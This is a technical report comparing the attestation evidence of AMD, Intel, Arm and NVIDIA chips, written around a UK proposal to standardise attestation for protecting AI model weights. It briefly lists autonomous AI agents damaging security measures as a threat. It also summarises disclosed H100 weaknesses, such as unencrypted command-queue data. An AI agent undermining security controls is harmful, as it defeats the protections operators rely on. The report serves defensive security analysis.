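# Standardising attestation reports across chip vendors as a root of trust for national AI sectors

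## What attestation is and what the British proposal asks for

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what hardware, firmware and software it is running. A chip in the machine uses a key that only it holds to sign a list of cryptographic hashes of the code the machine has loaded, and a remote verifier compares the list with approved values. A bank can use attestation to refuse transactions with a computer in an unknown state, and a hospital can use it before sending out patient records. AI developers have a further reason to want it, because their models often run on another company's computers, where a thief could steal a model by copying its weights, the trained parameters that encode what it can do.

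AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and the companies that license designs from Arm all sell chips that can sign such a statement, but each vendor has its own format, keys and checking rules. In its reply to a British government call for information, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry association, suggested research to make the statements interoperable, so that the UK's AI sector has a unified "root of trust". How attestation works determines what that phrase could mean.

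### A key for an approved machine

Suppose a developer has trained a model and rents machines in someone else's data centre to run it. Encryption protects the model's weights on the disk and on the network, but the processor must decrypt them to use them, and an administrator who controls the machine could then copy them out of memory. The developer therefore rents machines with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The decryption key should go only to a TEE on an approved machine running approved software.

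The usual vocabulary for this exchange comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, or RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), defines a set of roles that fit any processor design. It is an informational document that supplies a model and terminology and leaves data formats and protocols to other specifications. In one of its use cases, which is close to the developer's, a manufacturer withholds a machine learning model, or the key to it, until a device has passed attestation. In RATS terms, the rented machine is the attester, the service that checks the machine's statement is the verifier, and the developer's key server, which acts on the verifier's result, is the relying party.

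Attestation starts when the machine boots. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and the kernel can hash an application. Each hash is a measurement, and any change to the code changes it. Because each layer measures the next before handing over control, a tampered kernel cannot falsify its own measurement.

When the machine asks for the key, the verifier sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into one statement and signs it with its attestation key. This signed statement is the evidence, which vendors variously call a report, a quote or a token. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying a good statement recorded earlier, but it shows only that the chip signed after the verifier sent the number. The measurements may date from boot, and as Birkholz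 and colleagues point out, the machine's state can also change just after the signing.

A valid signature means little unless the verifier has reason to believe that the signing key is inside a genuine chip. The manufacturer provides that reason with an endorsement, typically a certificate for a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the hardware. Further certificates may link this one to the manufacturer's root certificate. The verifier already holds the root's public key as a trust anchor, a key it accepts as the start of a certificate chain. It follows the chain from the chip to the anchor and checks that no certificate has been revoked.

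The verifier compares the measurements with reference values only after that. These are the values the measurements should have if each component is in an approved state. The manufacturer often provides them, but the developer would have to provide them for its own software. The verifier's owner writes the policy for the comparison, which can require an exact match, membership in a set of approved values, or a value within a range.

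The verifier then signs an attestation result, which can be a plain yes or no, or a fuller description of the machine. The key server checks a fuller description against its own policy. If the result passes, the server releases the key. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes the same arrangement in its reply, in which the model's owner keeps the keys in hardware security modules (dedicated devices for guarding keys) and a machine that does not match the approved policy gets none.

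The messages can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives the result and presents it to the key server. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the key server, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. In both models, the developer's key server must be able to process the result but can leave evaluating the evidence to the verifier.

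Two more terms describe what the developer must still trust. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine it includes the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A TEE removes both from the TCB. The root of trust is the component or key that must be trusted without further proof because everything else is checked against it. Birkholz and colleagues apply the term to components that produce no evidence about themselves, so a verifier must rely on an endorsement alone. In the developer's case, the boot code in read-only memory is a root of trust on the machine, while the manufacturer's root key serves a similar purpose for the verifier. This loose usage matters a good deal for any proposal to unify the root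 of trust, because the term can refer to either.

### What a passed attestation proves

A passed attestation shows that a genuine chip from a known manufacturer signed a report of its loaded software, and that the software's hashes match the approved ones. It does not show that the software is trustworthy. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a post from an industry standards body, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. If a state forced a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, the customer would learn nothing useful from the hash of an opaque image. Publishing the deployed binaries and logging each release makes a secret substitution harder, but someone still has to inspect the code.

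Likewise, a hash can confirm that a machine loaded exactly the approved model weights, but it can't show how the model will behave. The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes in its reply that isolation does not protect against poisoned data or adversarial manipulation of an agent's memory, and that no one can fully prevent a model from being extracted through its ordinary query interface. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a malicious host can still infer things about protected code through side channels. An attacker who obtains an attestation key can also forge evidence.

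An endorsement usually covers every device a manufacturer makes, so it doesn't show who owns a particular device or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A developer who accepted any genuine chip with the right software would release the key even to a machine in an attacker's building, where the attacker could work on the hardware directly. To prevent this, a developer or a national scheme would have to either name particular devices or rely on an endorser who vouches only for machines held by known parties.

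### The British call for information

The UK government published *Secure AI infrastructure* on 29 January 2026. It came from a joint research programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (which tests advanced models for the government) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The programme aims to develop ways of protecting model weights and other sensitive assets, and so to make the UK a trusted place to build and run advanced AI. The three bodies listed four kinds of attack that worried them: theft of models, compromise of the data that models process, interference with models' behaviour or availability, and damage to security measures by autonomous AI agents already in use.

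The call was neither a procurement nor a funding competition. It asked companies and researchers for up to five unclassified pages, by 28 February, on the threats they saw and the technologies that might help. It set out eight areas that the programme might explore:

1. Cross-domain solutions, which control the flow of information between systems of different trust levels, adapted to AI workloads.
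2. Trusted computing foundations, including secure boot, identity and attestation.
3. Digital rights management for models, to prevent unauthorised copying and confirm that a system runs exactly the approved weights.
4. Verifiable confidential compute, meaning hardware protection of data in use, with better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance.
5. Advanced cryptography that could reduce the exposure of data and models.
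6. Monitoring of the high-speed links between accelerators, machines and storage.
7. Observability across whole AI systems, to detect and investigate compromises.
8. Defences against attacks that work through a model's own outputs.

In area 2, the UK government explicitly names attestation and defines it as evidence that systems are running approved configurations across the full stack, from hardware and firmware to model weights and agent components. In the layered scheme described above, each layer can provide evidence only about the layer it measured, so evidence about weights or agents requires approved software inside the TEE to measure them. A standard limited to what the chip reports at boot would not cover model weights or agent components.

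The government promised to use the replies to refine its research priorities and shape technical pilots, and said it might publish a short summary. In May 2026 the UK government page for the call still had no summary. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which followed in June, included £18 million for research on hardware security. It singled out memory security and promoted CHERI, a British technology that builds protection into the processor. In July the government announced that it would abolish DSIT, the department behind the call, and split its responsibilities among the Cabinet Office and two other departments, according to the UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), a notice of a committee hearing. The AI Security Institute continues to work on standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post from October, it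 offered to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and said it did not want to mandate requirements for frontier developers.

### The consortium's reply

The Confidential Computing Consortium sent its five-page reply on 27 February 2026, a day before the deadline, and named its executive director, Mike Bursell, as the point of contact. Most of the reply makes a general case for confidential computing, which uses attested TEEs to protect data while a processor works on it. Under area 2, the consortium calls remote attestation the cornerstone. Under area 3, it proposes key release as a form of digital rights management, with the decryption key bound to one attested software image.

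The consortium makes its proposal about vendors in a single sentence under area 4. It says research should focus on standardising system attestation reports so that they are interoperable across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA, "ensuring a unified 'root of trust' for the UK AI sector". The reply does not define the root of trust or name a candidate format, an organisation to run the work or a timetable. The government had not asked about differences between vendors, although it had asked respondents whether standards would speed adoption.

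The Confidential Computing Consortium's later blog post, *Securing the Agentic Future*, puts the request more strongly. It covers both the British reply and one to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and presents the two as calls on governments to "take an active role in standardisation". That description fits the American reply well enough, since the consortium urged the US to define assurance levels for confidential AI. The British reply only recommends a subject for research, which a government could fund while leaving the standards entirely to industry.

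The consortium has a direct interest in the answer, because its members include the companies whose reports it wants to align. It is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists the founding premier members as Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. AMD and NVIDIA joined the following year, along with Facebook, Oracle and others, according to Security Today's *Confidential Computing Membership Grows 60 Percent* (2020). Each premier member gets a voting seat on the governing board and another on the technical council, and the consortium listed an AMD vice-president among its premier representatives in June 2026. The vendors' membership gives the proposal some practical weight,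 since they would have to implement any common format, but it doesn't commit them to doing so. The consortium, whose founders include Alibaba and Huawei, was also not set up to serve one country's AI sector.

### A common format and a common root

A common report format would not create a common root of trust, though the consortium's sentence joins the two goals as though it would. If all four vendors adopted identical fields and encodings, a verifier could read every report with one piece of software, which would save engineering work and probably prevent some mistakes. But the verifier would still need AMD's root key to check an AMD chip and NVIDIA's to check an NVIDIA chip, and a developer would still depend on each company to guard its keys and build its hardware properly.

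A common root is also possible without a common format. A single British verifier could accept all the vendors' existing reports, check each by the rules for its format and sign every result with one key. Developers would then need only that verifier's key as their trust anchor. Birkholz and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms. They write that evidence is often very specific to a device and vendor, whereas results can be vendor-neutral, and that a relying party then needs a trust relationship with one entity instead of many. They also write that standardisation matters more for results than for evidence in the passport model.

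Such an arrangement would still need the vendors' keys, but the verifier, rather than the developers, would rely on them. The developers would also rely on the verifier, so anyone who stole its signing key could forge a passing result for any machine in the sector.

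## What AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA chips report

A single British verifier would have to read at least four kinds of evidence: reports from AMD processors, quotes from Intel processors, tokens that Arm specifies for chips built to its designs, and reports from NVIDIA GPUs. The first three describe a confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine run inside a TEE) and the platform beneath it. NVIDIA's report describes only the GPU, which depends on a confidential virtual machine on the processor to control it.

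### AMD's SEV-SNP report

AMD calls its technology for confidential virtual machines SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). A separate security processor on the chip runs firmware signed by AMD and produces the attestation report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets the report's length at 1,184 bytes and fixes the position of every field.

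The most important field for a developer who wants to release a key is a 48-byte measurement of the virtual machine. The firmware computes it at launch, and it does not change while the machine runs. The report has no field for measurements of software loaded later. The virtual machine can fill a separate 64-byte field with any data, usually the verifier's nonce, which the firmware copies into the report without interpreting it. Other fields hold platform settings and the policy the machine runs under, such as whether the host may debug it.

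AMD's report gives a security version number for each firmware component rather than a hash. AMD raises this number when a release fixes a security problem. On most recent server chips, the components are the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode (the low-level instructions that control the processor cores). AMD calls the set of numbers a TCB version.

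The chip normally signs with its versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from a TCB version. Each security update therefore brings a new key and a new certificate. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones, so a signature made with a given version's key is evidence that the firmware is at least that version. According to *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, documentation from the software company Edgeless Systems, AMD's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which signs the VCEK certificate. The verifier can fetch the VCEK certificate from AMD by supplying the chip's identifier and version numbers.

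The identifier is a 64-byte field in the report, although a platform setting can replace it with zeroes. A cloud provider that enrols with AMD can load a different signing key, the VLEK, which comes from a seed that AMD holds for that provider. The VLEK's certificate shows which cloud company the report came from. The provider can also stop its customers' machines from using the VCEK, whose certificate identifies the chip.

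### Intel's TDX quote

Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls the confidential virtual machine a trust domain. The evidence, called a quote, is also a binary structure. According to Intel's manual for its quoting library, version 4 of the format has a header and a body, and the body includes fields for TCB version numbers and the trust domain's attributes.

An Intel TDX quote can cover more of the software than AMD's report does. Umbra's software project documentation, *TDX Attestation*, describes one hash of the trust domain's initial configuration and a set of runtime registers that store further measurements. A program inside the trust domain could hash the model weights after loading them and add the result to a register, which the hardware would include in the signed quote. On AMD, the program would have to put the hash in the report's 64 free bytes or find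 another way to report it. This difference matters because the British government's definition of attestation extends to model weights and agent components.

Intel's signing process has an extra step. An Intel program called the quoting enclave, which runs in its own TEE, holds the attestation key that signs the quote. A second key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), certifies the quoting enclave and its key, and Intel issues the PCK's certificate. Intel's operator guide, *Infrastructure Setup*, describes checking the quote's signature through a certificate chain that ends at an Intel certificate authority.

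The unique identifier is in an extension of the PCK certificate, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), a proposal for proving which organisation manages a machine. The certificate normally accompanies the quote, but a verifier that kept only the body of the quote would lose the identifier. Intel's certificate service looks up a certificate by an encrypted form of this identifier plus security version numbers, so the certificate belongs to one chip at one patch level, much like AMD's.

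### Arm's CCA token

Arm designs processors that other companies manufacture, and its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a set of specifications for those companies to implement. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2026) define CCA's evidence in *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token*, a draft they submitted to the IETF as individuals. The draft is not an IETF standard, but it builds on one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). The evidence is encoded in CBOR, a compact binary format that labels each value so software can find a field without knowing its position.

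Arm's token combines a platform token, which describes the chip and its firmware, with a realm token, which describes the confidential virtual machine, or "realm". At boot, the main bootloader measures each piece of firmware and stores the hashes in an isolated hardware root of trust. Each component's entry must include its hash and an identifier for its signer, but its type and version are optional. The firmware that manages realms measures each realm's initial memory and state. It also keeps four further measurements that software in the realm can extend, as on Intel.

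In the reference design, the platform's attestation key signs the platform token and a second key signs the realm token. The platform token includes a hash of the second key's public half, which ties the two tokens together. A verifier has to check this link, because otherwise an attacker could pair a healthy machine's platform token with a realm token from elsewhere.

The Arm CCA reference design uses raw public keys for platforms, with no certificate chain. An authorised endorser supplies each key to the verifier with two identifiers, one for the platform's design and one for the individual machine's key. *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), a companion draft, lists verification keys alongside reference values as things a verifier must obtain separately. A manufacturer may use a certificate chain instead, but its tokens must then name a different profile. Of the vendors on the consortium's list,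 AMD and Intel each have a root key that a verifier can install once, whereas "Arm" could mean a registry of keys from each company that builds a CCA chip.

CCA was also less mature than the other three. Sakurai's experiments used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Arm's licensees may be freer than AMD or Intel to adopt a common format, since they have fewer deployed machines to keep compatible.

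### NVIDIA's GPU report

Much of what is publicly known about NVIDIA's attestation evidence comes from outside the company. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, uses intercepted reports and certificates to reconstruct how the H100 GPU attests. The report has 64 records, each containing the measurement type, a size and a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

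NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines its built-in secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The chain from that key to NVIDIA's root has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation key certificate and the device identity certificate, which distinguishes one GPU from another. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked.

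The records cover the GPU's own state. A verifier needs the CPU's evidence to check the program that sends work to the GPU and the weights that program loads.

### Differences of encoding and differences of meaning

| | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote | Arm CCA token | NVIDIA H100 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Binary, fixed positions | Binary, header and body | CBOR, labelled values | 64 structured records and an identifying block |
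| Customer's software | One hash, at launch | Initial hash and runtime registers | Initial hash and four extendable measurements | Not covered |
| Firmware | Security version numbers | Security version numbers | Hash and signer for each component, optional version | Hashes, with driver and VBIOS identifiers |
| Signing key | VCEK (one chip) or VLEK (one cloud provider) | Attestation key, vouched for by the chip's PCK | Platform key, plus a second key for the realm | Key derived from the GPU's secret and firmware |
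| Path to the trust anchor | Intermediate certificate, then AMD's root | PCK certificate, then Intel's certificate authority | Registered public key, or a manufacturer's certificate chain | Device identity, provisioner and model certificates, then NVIDIA's root |
| Unique identifier | Field in the report, which the platform can blank | Extension of the PCK certificate | Identifier of the platform key, in the platform token | Device identity certificate |

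Software can handle most of the first row. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), a draft by a Google engineer, gives rules for turning each field of AMD's report into an entry in CoRIM, a format the IETF is developing for reference values and endorsements. Sakurai's tool reads the unique identifier from AMD, Intel and Arm evidence, although the vendors put it in different places, and compares it with an organisation's own certificate in less than ten milliseconds.

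Glaze's rules correctly split an AMD TCB version into eight numbered bytes, but they leave out which component each byte describes. On the AMD generations codenamed Milan and Genoa, the first byte is the bootloader's version. On the newer Turin chips, AMD put another component first, so the bootloader's version is in the second byte. A policy that required the first byte to be at least 4 would check different firmware on Turin than on Milan and Genoa. A lookup table solves this if the verifier knows the chip's generation and someone maintains the table.

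Other differences, such as what a nonce proves, have no such fix because the chips record different facts. An AMD chip builds and signs the whole report when the virtual machine requests it, so a nonce in the report shows that the signature on the firmware numbers is recent too. In Arm's reference design, the verifier's nonce goes into the realm token. The platform token's nonce field contains the hash of the realm key instead, and the management firmware obtains this token when it starts up. A common format could have a "nonce" field for both vendors, but for Arm it would prove only that the realm evidence was fresh, while a relying party might reasonably assume that it covered all the evidence.

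AMD reports also differ in what they identify. Glaze's draft has to define one class of AMD evidence that identifies a chip and another that identifies a cloud provider, because a report signed with a VLEK authenticates the provider rather than the chip. A hospital that wants its data processed only on certain machines needs the first class, while a bank that trusts a particular cloud company might prefer the second. Translating a report cannot convert one class into the other.

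"Debug" also means different things in AMD and Arm reports. AMD's policy field shows whether the host may decrypt the virtual machine's memory for debugging. The lifecycle field in Arm's platform token shows whether the platform's own firmware is in a debugging state. Both kinds of debugging can expose secrets, but a verifier that translated both fields into "debugging off" would obscure whether the result applied to the virtual machine or to the firmware beneath it.

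Each vendor measures the starting state of a virtual machine by its own procedure, so a developer who runs the same software on AMD, Intel and Arm needs a separate reference hash for each. Converting the hashes to a common encoding would not make them equal.

### Is this machine's firmware up to date?

A relying party could ask this question, and a common format would presumably have a field for the answer, but the verifier would reach it in four different ways.

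**AMD.** The report contains four TCB versions, and the verifier has to choose among them. The current version describes the firmware now running. The committed version is the lowest the host can roll back to. The launch version describes the firmware that was running when the virtual machine started or arrived from another machine. The reported version is the one the chip used to derive its signing key. The host can set it lower than the installed version but not higher. AMD allows a lower setting so that a cloud provider can install an update before its customers have fetched the new certificates.

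In AMD's example, a machine boots with firmware 1.51.1 and the host provisionally installs 1.51.21. The current version is then 1.51.21, but the committed version remains 1.51.1, and the host can still return to the old release. A verifier that checks only the current version would accept a machine that might be running the old firmware an hour later. A cautious verifier would set a minimum for the committed version, and perhaps for the launch version, since an attacker could have exploited a flaw before the update. The microcode number is the lowest patch level on any core, so it doesn't overstate how well patched the machine is.

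None of these numbers shows whether a newer release exists. The verifier's owner has to follow AMD's security notices and set the minimum.

**Intel.** The quote and the PCK certificate contain version numbers too, but Intel publishes data that assigns a status to each combination of numbers, such as up to date, out of date or revoked. There are also intermediate statuses, for instance for machines whose firmware is current but whose configuration still needs changing. Intel says the check is meant to ensure that all TCB components are up to date, or at an expected level.

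The verifier therefore doesn't need to decide which numbers are good enough, although its owner can set a different standard. But the result depends on the date of Intel's data. If Intel publishes a new fix, the same quote can change from up to date to out of date without any change to the machine. A verifier using an old copy of the data would still pass it.

**Arm.** The platform token lists firmware components by hash, so a verifier cannot tell from two hashes which release came first. The version text could help, but it is optional and each component's vendor decides what it means. Frost and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of a component's releases and accept any of them, or require a minimum position on the list. This would require someone to compile such lists for every manufacturer's firmware.

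They also describe a looser policy that accepts any component signed by a known party. This would show who made the firmware but not how old it is. If a manufacturer allows firmware updates without a restart, each update extends the original hash, and the verifier must replay a log of updates to reproduce the resulting hash.

**NVIDIA.** The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS identifiers from the report, downloads NVIDIA's files of expected measurements for those versions, checks the files' signatures and compares their hashes with those in the report. A match proves that the GPU is running a genuine copy of the version it reports, but an old release would also match its own file. To confirm that the firmware is recent, the verifier's owner would have to set a minimum version in the policy or rely on NVIDIA to revoke the certificate behind the old file.

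Depending on the check, then, a "yes" could mean that the version exceeds a minimum the verifier chose, that Intel considered the version current on a certain date, that the hash is on an approved list, or that the firmware is authentic for its version. A standard could make the answers comparable by defining "up to date", for example as having no publicly known serious flaw for which the vendor has released a fix. AMD, NVIDIA and each manufacturer of Arm chips would then have to publish a dated judgement on every release, as Intel does. The vendors would have to agree to provide this continuing service as well as to use the standard's format.

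### Cloud providers add their own wrappers

Customers often don't receive this evidence in the vendor's specified format. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that clouds wrap hardware evidence in their own envelopes. Their example is Trustee, an open-source verifier from the Confidential Containers project. It treats Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as four platforms, because it handles each one separately on ordinary servers and on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

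Azure's wrapper is a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a software version of a security chip that stores and signs measurements. The hardware evidence authenticates the virtual TPM's key, and the virtual TPM signs measurements of the software that starts afterwards. This gives AMD machines the later measurements that AMD's report lacks. The verifier must also check two signed statements and the link between them, and the TCB grows to include the virtual TPM's software. A verifier written to AMD's specification alone could confirm that the hardware report was genuine but could not interpret the rest.

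Sadri Sinaki and colleagues divide a verifier's work into steps that depend on the platform to different degrees. Parsing the evidence and checking it against endorsements both need platform-specific code. Comparing the claims with policy can use general code, but the values are still platform-specific because AMD and Intel use different conventions for measurements and TCB fields. Only signing the final result is the same on every platform. Each new wrapper adds code that must handle data from a potential attacker, and in the usual design a bug in any one parser can compromise the verifier for all platforms.

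The consortium's proposal names only chip vendors. Even if AMD and Intel agreed on one format, Azure's customers would still receive it inside Microsoft's wrapper. The standard would need to cover the wrapper too, or the consortium would need to persuade cloud providers to expose the hardware evidence directly.

### What outsiders could check on the H100

NVIDIA publishes the code of its GPU kernel drivers and of nvTrust, its attestation software, but keeps most of the rest closed. Gu and colleagues added monitoring to the open drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They tested on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, but their system did not yet support attaching more than one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

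This was enough for the researchers to recover the certificate chain and the steps that a verifier follows, since both pass through software they could observe. They could not determine for certain which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report. NVIDIA attributed the job to the Foundation Security Processor in a conference talk but to the Secure Processor in its patents. The researchers argue that the difference has no effect on security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but an auditor would need to know which processor's firmware to examine. The researchers also could not see the exact order in which the internal processors start.

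The researchers ran into the same limit when they tested the GPU's defences. With confidential mode on, they read the GPU's entire 16 MB space of control registers from the host, about 4.2 million reads. Of these, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that the firewall was working, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not publicly document what each register does, so the researchers could not judge whether the exposed ones were harmless.

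They then examined six paths by which data moves between the processor and the GPU. On some, they found information that the host could read or alter. For example, the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the queue information around them, which might let an attacker reorder, repeat or drop commands. For the path that carries customers' own computations, through NVIDIA's CUDA software, they could offer only informed speculation because the relevant code is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

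A GPU with these weaknesses could still pass attestation, since its firmware would match the hashes that NVIDIA published. A shared format would make the 64 records easier to read, but it would not show what the firmware does. If the UK wanted assurance that did not rely on NVIDIA's word, it would need access to specifications or source code, which it would have to negotiate separately from the format. The results also go out of date quickly. The driver code suggests that NVIDIA changed the start-up sequence in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

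Custom accelerators widen the gap. Gu and colleagues cite research designs for confidential computing on other kinds of AI processor, whose hardware is generally easier to modify than a commercial GPU. The consortium's vendor list does not cover Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which run many of Google's own and its customers' models. Google designs these chips and operates most of the data centres that house them. A customer renting an NVIDIA GPU can use the manufacturer's endorsement as a check on the cloud provider, but for a TPU in Google's cloud, the endorser and the provider would be the same company.

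## Common formats for attestation evidence

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025, RFC 9711) defines the IETF's common format for evidence. Arm based its CCA token on EAT, while AMD, Intel and NVIDIA chips still use their own formats. Even if those three companies switched to EAT, a verifier might not be able to read all their tokens, because EAT leaves many choices to whoever uses it.

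### The Entity Attestation Token

An EAT is a signed set of claims. Each claim gives one piece of information about a device as a name and a value. A token from a fictional server might contain these claims:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "k3Vq9TzLw0RbYx7M",
  "ueid": "AhorPE1ebw",
  "oemid": 54321,
  "swname": "Example Server Firmware",
  "swversion": ["2.4.1"],
  "dbgstat": "disabled"
}
```

The six claims give, in order, the verifier's nonce, what is effectively the device's serial number, the device's manufacturer, the software's name, the software's version, and a status showing that debugging is off. The device signs the whole set with its attestation key.

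This example uses JSON, a text format common on the web. A token can also use CBOR, the compact binary format that Arm's token uses. In the CBOR version, a registered number replaces each claim's name ("dbgstat" becomes 263). Both formats label every claim, so a vendor can add a claim without changing the others.

EAT also defines what some claims mean. Lundblade and colleagues specify five values for debug status, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently", and vendors cannot add others. A token can contain submodules, which are groups of claims about parts of a device, and a submodule inherits nothing from the token that contains it. A vendor could therefore report one debug status for a virtual machine and another for the firmware beneath it. This would prevent the confusion that translating AMD's and Arm's debug fields into a single field could cause.

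### Why two valid tokens can be incompatible

Lundblade and colleagues describe EAT as a framework for defining tokens for particular uses. EAT has no mandatory claims, so the example above would still be valid without its software version or debug status. Vendors may add proprietary claims, and by default a receiver must ignore any claim it cannot interpret. A manufacturer could therefore put its firmware hashes in a proprietary claim, and a verifier that does not support that claim would skip them without reporting an error.

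Some of the common claims are also loosely specified. The software name is free text with no rules, the manufacturer's identifier can take any of three forms, and each manufacturer decides how precisely to identify a hardware model.

The encoding and the cryptography also vary. One vendor might send CBOR tokens with a full certificate chain, while another sends JSON tokens that include only a key identifier and use a different signing algorithm. Both would conform to RFC 9711, but a verifier built for the first vendor's tokens could not check the second's.

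A profile is a document that removes these choices by fixing the encoding, the signing algorithms, the method for identifying the key, the proof of freshness and the required claims. Each token can name its profile in a claim. If the profile is complete, a receiver that follows it can decode and verify every token from a sender that also follows it, though the profile may assume that the receiver already has the right keys.

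Profiles are easy to create because they don't have to be registered or go through the IETF, and a token may even refer to a profile that outsiders cannot read. Any change to a profile's requirements creates a new profile. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA could all adopt EAT, each with its own profile, and a verifier would still need three sets of rules. The Confidential Computing Consortium's proposal would therefore need to include one shared profile, or at least a small number of them.

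### Wrapping evidence without translating it

A second IETF standard, RFC 9999, defines a wrapper that lets software carry different kinds of evidence without any agreement on their contents. The IETF published it in July 2026 as *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The wrapper must contain a label for the message's format and the message itself as a string of bytes. An optional third part shows whether the message is evidence, an attestation result or something else.

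The label is usually a media type, the kind of name a web server sends a browser to identify a file as a PNG image. A wrapped AMD report would consist of a label for AMD's format and the bytes the chip produced. AMD's signature would remain valid because those bytes would be unchanged.

In the background-check model, the developer's key server would forward this message to the verifier, which would use the label to select the right parser. If the developer later rented Intel machines, the verifier would need an Intel parser, but the key server and its protocol with the verifier could stay the same. Several messages can also be combined into a collection, for example one each from a server's processor, GPU and network card.

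The wrapper provides no security of its own, so Birkholz and colleagues require whoever assembles a collection of evidence about one device to bind the parts cryptographically. Otherwise an attacker could replace one part with evidence from an uncompromised GPU elsewhere.

Wrapping is the easiest way to handle several formats because the chips don't have to change. A vendor has to register a media type for its format or reuse an existing one with a profile. Wrapping also achieves the least, however, because the verifier still needs a parser, trust anchors and policy rules for every format.

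### Translating evidence or changing what chips produce

A verifier can convert each format into one internal form and write its policies for that form. *Evidence Transformations* (D'Amato, Draper and Smith, 2025), an IETF draft co-written by an AMD engineer, proposes rules for this. The rules convert three formats that server components use into the internal form of CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for reference values.

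Most of the rules copy a value from one field to another, such as a firmware's security version number. Others must also preserve the fact that a value was not reported. One of the formats has a debugging flag and a second bit that shows whether the flag is meaningful. The rule records debugging as on or off only if the second bit is set. A translator that read only the flag could turn "not reported" into "debugging off".

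Translated evidence also cannot be checked against the device's signature, because the device signed the original bytes. The rules record which keys signed the original, but anyone who receives only the translation has to trust the translator to have checked those signatures. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the verifier becomes part of the trusted computing base of everyone who relies on it, and a mistake could give an attacker access.

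Someone must also write and maintain rules for each format. The draft has no rules for AMD's SEV-SNP report or Intel's TDX quote. A separate draft by Glaze covers AMD's report, but its second version was due to expire in April 2026, and a third did not appear until October.

With native adoption, the chip itself signs evidence in the standard format, so the verifier can check the signature directly, without a translator. This option is the cleanest but requires the most work from vendors. AMD produces its report in firmware and Intel signs its quote with a program, so both might be able to add a format without new hardware. They would still have to support the old formats for as long as customers' verifiers needed them.

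Sadri Sinaki and colleagues discuss an ambitious version of this idea, a universal report format proposed by Ott and colleagues. The verifier would check signatures and compare measurements with signed reference data, using very little vendor-specific code. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues object that the verifier's owner would still have to decide who may sign the reference data and track revocations. Each attester would also have to hold complete, current data for all its components, which would move maintenance from one verifier to many machines.

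This objection is especially strong for a national scheme, because a single British verifier could maintain one set of parsers and translation rules for the whole sector. The UK would therefore gain less from native adoption than a country in which every developer ran its own verifier.

### Formats for the components inside a server

An AI server also contains accelerators, network cards and drives that run their own firmware. The industry has two established standards for checking them.

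The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by DMTF, an industry body that sets standards for managing computers, defines the messages that one component uses to query another. A processor can request a GPU's certificates, then send a nonce and request measurements. The GPU returns a signed set of measurement blocks, each with a type, a size and a value. The type shows whether the value describes, for instance, the boot code in read-only memory, updatable firmware, a hardware configuration or a security version number.

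NVIDIA uses SPDM for GPU attestation, which probably explains why each record in the H100's report has a type, a size and a hash. The type narrows down what the hash describes, but a verifier needs information from the vendor to know which piece of firmware the hash covers and what its value should be.

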